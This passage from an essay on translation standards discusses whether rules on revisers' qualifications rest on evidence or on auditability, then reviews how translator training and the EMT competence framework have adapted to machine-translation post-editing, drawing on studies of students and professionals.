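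The rules may record what experienced translators and their employers have learned. Mossop writes in *Empirical studies of revision* that revisers learn by trial and error, by working under an experienced translator, or in workshops. People who learn this way may know a good deal that nobody has tested. Robert's results are some evidence that they do, because revision manuals recommended comparing the texts long before she confirmed that it helps.

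Large institutions also revise translations, though they don't need a certificate to attract customers. *Conceptos teóricos fundamentales en la revisión de traducciones* (Parra-Galiano, 2017) compares how the two standards and the manual of the European Commission's translation department treat revision. An institution that bears the consequences of errors in its own documents has a reason to find out which checks work. But the Commission's revisers are also translators, so its practice doesn't show whether other people could revise translations.

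Experience is also much better evidence for the rule on comparing the translation with the source than for the rule on revisers' qualifications. An agency that skips the comparison will sooner or later hear from a client about a missing sentence, but an agency that has only ever employed translators as revisers will never learn how well other bilinguals would have done.

The other explanation is that the rules protect translators' work and give companies something to sell. Translation companies and translators both help write the standards and can gain from them. Crossley notes that companies can be certified to show clients that they take a regulated approach. ATC sells certification, and has reported that over 450 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting display a badge for "ISO 17100 Qualified Status" in its directory. Such a badge helps a translator find work whether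 or not the qualification behind it makes them a better reviser.

The form of the rules fits this explanation. An auditor who reads no Portuguese can inspect a diploma, count years on a CV and confirm that a second person's name appears on the job, but can't tell whether the reviser noticed a missing "not". The qualification routes rely on degrees and experience, whereas rules that were only about ability would probably include some measure of how many errors a reviser finds.

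Being easy to audit is not a sign of bad faith, though, since buyers have the same problem as auditors and may reasonably prefer an imperfect credential to no information. Protecting the profession also can't fully explain the standards. A compulsory reviser raises the cost of every translation for the companies that help write the rules, and ISO 18587 creates less work for translators than it could have, because it requires only one post-editor.

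The two explanations seem to apply to different rules. Experiments support comparing the translation with the source, and there is reasonable support for adding another reader. Requiring post-editors to be able to translate makes sense as long as they must also fix the errors they find. Nobody seems to have shown that people who just meet the specific requirements for degrees and years of experience check better than people who just miss them, and the more likely explanation for those requirements is that they are convenient for auditors.

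This matters most for languages in which few people have such credentials, which is why critics call the rules Eurocentric. A speaker of a small language may find that no university teaches translation into it and that there is too little paid work to build up five years of experience. That person could be the best available checker of a machine-translated health leaflet and still not qualify under either standard.

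## How translator training changed when machines took over drafting

A translation degree is one way to qualify as a post-editor under ISO's standards, so the design of these degrees affects how well graduates will check machine output. Students traditionally learned by translating texts from scratch and having a teacher correct their translations. Many students today will spend much of their careers correcting machine drafts, and their teachers disagree about how much practice they still need in translating unaided.

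If checking a translation requires the skill to produce one, a programme that cut unaided translation to make room for post-editing would train worse checkers. If it doesn't, students could practise checking directly and might not need to spend two years translating unaided.

### How much of the work is post-editing

The best regular figures come from the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), a yearly survey of translation companies, freelancers and others in the trade. According to Lesznyák's summary of three editions, the use of machine translation in professional work rose from more than 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025. Popular and academic estimates in those years were higher, at over 50%, 60% and 63%.

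Clients order post-editing from companies much less often than translators use machine translation. Post-editing made up only 12% of services in 2022 and 16% in 2023. Standard human translation fell from 41% in 2021 to 31% in 2022, then rose to 32% in 2023, but most of the share it lost in 2022 went to other services, such as technical writing and multimedia. Translators probably also use machine drafts for jobs that companies sell as ordinary translation, which would explain the gap.

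Language models arrived later, and only about 10% of respondents used AI in the 2024 survey. A year later, 43% of independent professionals and 34% of companies did. By early 2026, ATC found that almost every language company used AI, though to very different extents. In 2024, ELIS respondents rated AI translations as similar to good machine translation or slightly worse. That opinion is already out of date, given Gemini's results at WMT the following year.

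Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* cites a survey in which 90% to 98% of those using machine translation or language models still did at least some post-editing. That could mean a quick read, so the survey doesn't show how carefully they checked.

New translators may not have much choice about post-editing. In a 2021 survey of 150 translators by the Hungarian agency Hunnect, also cited by Lesznyák, 78% of those who had post-edited did so because an agency had told them to.

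In the 2025 ELIS, 43% of respondents thought that AI might eventually replace translators, which could put students off the subject. ATC's *Universities hold the key to reversing the UK’s language crisis* describes a joint report in which three British professional bodies urge universities to protect and strengthen their language courses. The appeal is evidence that the profession is worried, but it covers languages in general and does not show how many translation programmes have closed or whether machine translation contributed.

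### What the European curriculum asks of graduates

Teachers began to plan for post-editing work before there was much of it. They held the first workshop on teaching machine translation in 2001, and O'Brien proposed a course in post-editing in 2002. In 2009, the European Master's in Translation (EMT), a network of master's programmes that the European Union recognises, published a framework of the competences graduates should have, which it has updated three times since.

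| Version | Areas of competence |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Service provision, surrounded by language, intercultural, information mining, technological and thematic competence |
| 2017 | Language and culture; translation; technology; personal and interpersonal; service provision |
| 2022 | The same five, with small changes |
| 2026 | Linguistic and cultural; transfer; digital and technological; thematic and information research; (inter)personal and service provision |

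Lesznyák notes that the 2022 framework lists post-editing under translation skills rather than technology skills. According to Slator, the framework also treats machine translation literacy, which includes knowing what the systems can and can't do, as an essential part of professional translation competence.

In *Competence Framework 2026*, Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues (2026) use "translator" in a broad sense that includes revisers and post-editors. They expect graduates to be able to translate, post-edit, judge the quality of automatic translations and build workflows around these tools. The framework therefore does not provide for a graduate who can check a translation but not write one. The network behind the framework was deciding what a translation degree should cover, and did not have to show that post-editors need everything in it.

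The new version also gives subject knowledge and research an area of their own. They were two separate competences in 2009, but the 2017 and 2022 versions made both part of translation. Temizöz's experiment with the Turkish engineers suggests the change is sensible, because most of her translators failed on a few technical terms.

The 2026 framework acknowledges that, because so many people use English as a common language, some translators will have to work into a language that isn't their own. This change could also make checking harder. The Antwerp students, who failed to repair about half of the errors they had detected in DeepL's French, were working into their second language. A programme that prepares students to post-edit into English may have to spend more time on writing English, however it teaches machine translation.

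Besides post-editing, courses on translation technology now have to cover the basics of machine learning, the evaluation of machine output and the use of language models, as well as older translation tools. Students may also learn to assess risk, which Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra include in their model of post-editing competence. For example, a student might have to decide which parts of a medical leaflet need a word-by-word comparison with the source and which could cause little harm if slightly wrong.

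Some of this training takes place outside the classroom. The Brussels Times' *AI translation tools under scrutiny in new EU-backed student project* reports that the European Commission's translation department has invited EMT students to help improve how language models are evaluated in EU languages. The European Commission's *Language industry* page describes short placements in which translation professors also learn, by watching professional translators and project managers at work.

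### Whether students should translate unaided first

According to Lesznyák, researchers seem to agree that students can and must learn to post-edit. They disagree about whether students should learn it before, after or alongside ordinary translation, and whether it needs its own course.

The help-page sentence about the logo on "the traveler ticket" shows why the order might matter. A student who translates it into Spanish unaided has to find a word for "ticket" and will probably discover that Spanish has different words for different kinds, while one who starts from the machine's draft sees *entrada* and may never wonder whether another word would be better.

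Several researchers' work supports teaching unaided translation first, although not all of them were writing about the order of teaching. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra make translation competence the foundation of their house model, and Wang, Cui and Xu also describe post-editing competence as building on it. Yamada concluded from his experiments with students that people need translation training to post-edit neural output. Pym's definition of translation competence suggests how the training might help. Someone used to producing several versions of a sentence can compare the machine's draft with alternatives, and may be less inclined to settle for the first version they see.

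The main reason to teach translation and post-editing together from the start is that graduates will do both. A teacher can also get students to think about a draft's choices, for instance by asking them to suggest two words for "ticket" before they see the machine's. Lesznyák recommends including the theory and practice of post-editing in translation courses so that students don't form mistaken ideas about it, such as underestimating the effort needed to produce a good text. This supports combining the two but doesn't determine which should come first.

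It may also be hard to stop students from using machine translation. In Lesznyák's study, 13 of the students who returned for the second round had translated from scratch in the first. Three of those 13 post-edited in the second round, and Lesznyák attributes such switches to students not following instructions. If a programme plans a year of unaided translation, its students may do less of it than planned.

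Part of the disagreement is about what post-editing is. Lesznyák reports that translators and researchers, such as Do Carmo and Moorkens, tend to regard it as translation with a machine's help, while companies, which have a financial interest, tend to treat it as revision. If it is translation, Lesznyák points out, there is no theoretical reason to tell post-editors to change as little as possible, because the text is theirs and the draft is only a suggestion. Students would then have to be able to translate. If it is revision, they could learn to find and fix faults in someone else's text, and experiments would be needed to determine whether they must also be able to translate.

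O'Brien thought in 2021 that the timing and format of post-editing training mattered less than including it in the programme at all.

### Two years of training in Szeged

Lesznyák's study is one of the few to follow the same students through a whole programme. It compared trainees who translated from English with trainees who post-edited. They did one task at the start of their two-year course at the University of Szeged in Hungary and another at the end, and Lesznyák tested their skills both times.

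The table gives the average number of errors per student at the start. Lesznyák reports the accuracy figures, and the others follow from the published differences between error types. The confidence intervals imply that 16 students translated and 15 post-edited.

| Errors at the start of training | Translating | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| Style | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fluency | 5.4 | 4.8 |
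| Terminology | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Total | 27.1 | 22.2 |

Accuracy accounts for almost three quarters of the difference between the two groups. The machine's draft therefore seems to have helped beginners mostly with getting the meaning right, and hardly at all with terminology.

Lesznyák found that students made significantly more terminology errors by the end of the programme, and that they often couldn't distinguish technical terms from everyday words. A student who takes a term for an ordinary word has no reason to look it up, and the machine's translation of it will usually seem fine. She recommends warning students against relying on a machine's terms and having them search machine translations for wrong or inconsistent terms.

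In tests of individual skills, Lesznyák found that students' reading in English improved significantly over the two years, but their English grammar didn't change. Most of the improvement in reading seems to have come from students for whom English was the secondary foreign language. The students' knowledge of linguistics, the subject of the task, didn't improve either, which is not surprising because nobody had taught it to them.

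The gain in reading could help students check translations, since a checker has to understand the source text closely to notice when a fluent translation differs from it in meaning. Lesznyák tentatively suggests that translating may itself improve reading. But the students also had a 90-minute language class each week, and the study had no comparison group that took the class without learning to translate.

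The students' beliefs about translation changed too, and by the end their scores were similar to those other studies had found among professional translators. Lesznyák thinks theory classes, teachers' feedback and the students' own discoveries could all have contributed. She regards the change in beliefs as a major one that affects performance, though the scores could also have risen because the students had learned what their teachers believe.

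Lesznyák's most relevant finding for the dispute over order is that some students couldn't decide whether a piece of machine output was acceptable, and that these students tended to perform worse. She offers three possible explanations, and each would lead to a different timetable:

- If students lack practice in judging machine translations, they should start post-editing early and do a lot of it.
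- If they have translated too little themselves to know what an acceptable translation looks like, they need more unaided translation.
- If their knowledge of the languages is too weak, they need language classes more than either.

Lesznyák's study can't show which of these explanations is right. The two groups did different tasks in the tests, but she didn't assign one group to learn by translating and the other by post-editing. The study was also small, with ten students who translated both times and 13 who post-edited both times. With groups of that size, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is far larger than most curriculum changes are likely to produce.

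### What beginners do with a draft

A project on legal translation compared students at different stages of training instead of following the same ones for years. The 54 first-year master's students had little or no experience of specialised translation or post-editing, while the 110 final-year students had studied legal translation and the basics of machine translation. Some students translated from scratch, and others post-edited neural machine translation output. An early analysis covered 40 students, ten in each of four groups.

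| Average time | From scratch | Post-editing | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 43 minutes | 26 minutes | 40% |
| Final-year students | 70 minutes | 67 minutes | 4% |

The first-year students finished much faster when they had a draft, while the final-year students took almost as long to correct one as to write their own. One explanation is that beginners accept the draft while trained students check it. At Antwerp, students who spent longer on post-editing detected more errors, so the extra time may well have been useful.

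These times don't show whether the final-year students' texts were better. The students might have been looking up terms that were already right, or rewriting good sentences in their own style. They had also studied law-related texts, so their caution could come from knowing what can go wrong in a contract rather than from having translated a lot. Testing a group of law students with good English could help separate these two explanations.

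An older study suggests that beginners accepted too much even when machine drafts were clumsier. Guerberof Arenas, in *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-Editing from a Quality and Productivity*, describes Depraetere's (2010) analysis of texts post-edited by ten translation trainees. The trainees followed instructions not to rephrase a sentence if its meaning was clear, but they weren't critical enough of the content and left errors that the instructions required them to correct. Depraetere saw this as a striking difference in mindset between trainees and professionals. The novices in Stasimioti and Sosoni's later study under-edited in much the same way.

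Both sides of the dispute have to account for under-editing. Those who want students to translate first can argue that trainees accept bad sentences because they have written too few good ones, while supporters of teaching both skills from the start can reply that the trainees needed someone to show them the errors they had missed. *Lost in post-editing* (Latorraca, 2023), an exploratory study, makes the same comparison through trainees' perceptions of their own performance in post-editing and translation from English into Italian.

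Guerberof Arenas tested 24 professional translators on software help texts, which they either translated from English into Spanish themselves or post-edited from the output of a statistical system. Two of the translators were under 25 and had been post-editing for about as long as they had worked in the field. On average, these two post-edited faster than any other group, although some of the more experienced translators were faster than either of them. She suggests that people who have worked with machine output since the start of their careers may find post-editing easier.

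| Average words per minute | From scratch | Post-editing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two youngest translators | 16.2 | 30.2 | 86% |
| Most experienced group | 13.2 | 21.1 | 60% |
| Experienced, but not in post-editing | 9.4 | 17.9 | 91% |

These results offer no real evidence that learning to translate and post-edit at the same time makes someone a better post-editor. The two young translators were also the fastest group on average when translating from scratch, and a machine draft sped them up no more than it did translators with little or no post-editing experience. Speed is a poor measure of how many errors a person catches, and two people are too few to settle the question.

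### Post-editors who never learned to translate

Researchers do not seem to have published a trial in which one group of bilinguals learned only to post-edit, another learned to translate, and both then checked the same drafts. Without such a trial, nobody knows how much of a translation course a post-editor could skip.

Many people post-edit without having learned to translate, but they usually haven't learned to post-edit either. The bilingual health workers in Turner's study had written instructions rather than a course, and the computer scientists in the Basque Country were also largely untrained. When such people do worse than translators, this could be because they can't translate or because nobody has taught them to check. Even someone who qualifies under ISO's rules through years of post-editing may have learned little about the errors they miss, because they never hear about the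 ones that nobody else notices.

Academics are one group of non-translators that has received more attention. From 2022 to 2025, a Spanish project led by the University of Málaga worked on teaching them to post-edit machine translations of research abstracts, using an online escape room where players would learn by solving puzzles. The researchers first surveyed 253 academics at 42 public universities about their attitudes to machine translation and post-editing. A course like this could show whether academics improve with training. To show whether they can post-edit well without translation training, the researchers would also have to compare them with people who have that training and know the subject equally well.

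A trial could randomly assign bilinguals to three courses of the same length. The first group would only translate, with a teacher correcting their work. The second would only post-edit, using drafts with known errors so that the teacher could show them every error they had missed and every good passage they had made worse. The third would split its time between translating and post-editing. At the end, all three groups would mark and correct the errors in new drafts, and translate a few passages from scratch.

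If the strict claim is right, the second group would do worse at checking than the first, even though checking is all it practised. But practice with known errors could make the second group better at finding a missing "not", which takes close comparison and little writing. The same group might struggle with a phrase like "the PS cup", because fixing it means writing new French. A school that found this pattern could use a fairly short course to train some people to find errors, and leave the repairs to translators.

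The trial would have to include drafts from a system the students hadn't practised on. A student who has spent a term correcting one system's drafts may have learned where that system goes wrong, which is useful only until the next version comes out. Translation training might be more useful in the long run if it prepares people for errors they haven't seen before, but nobody has tested that either.
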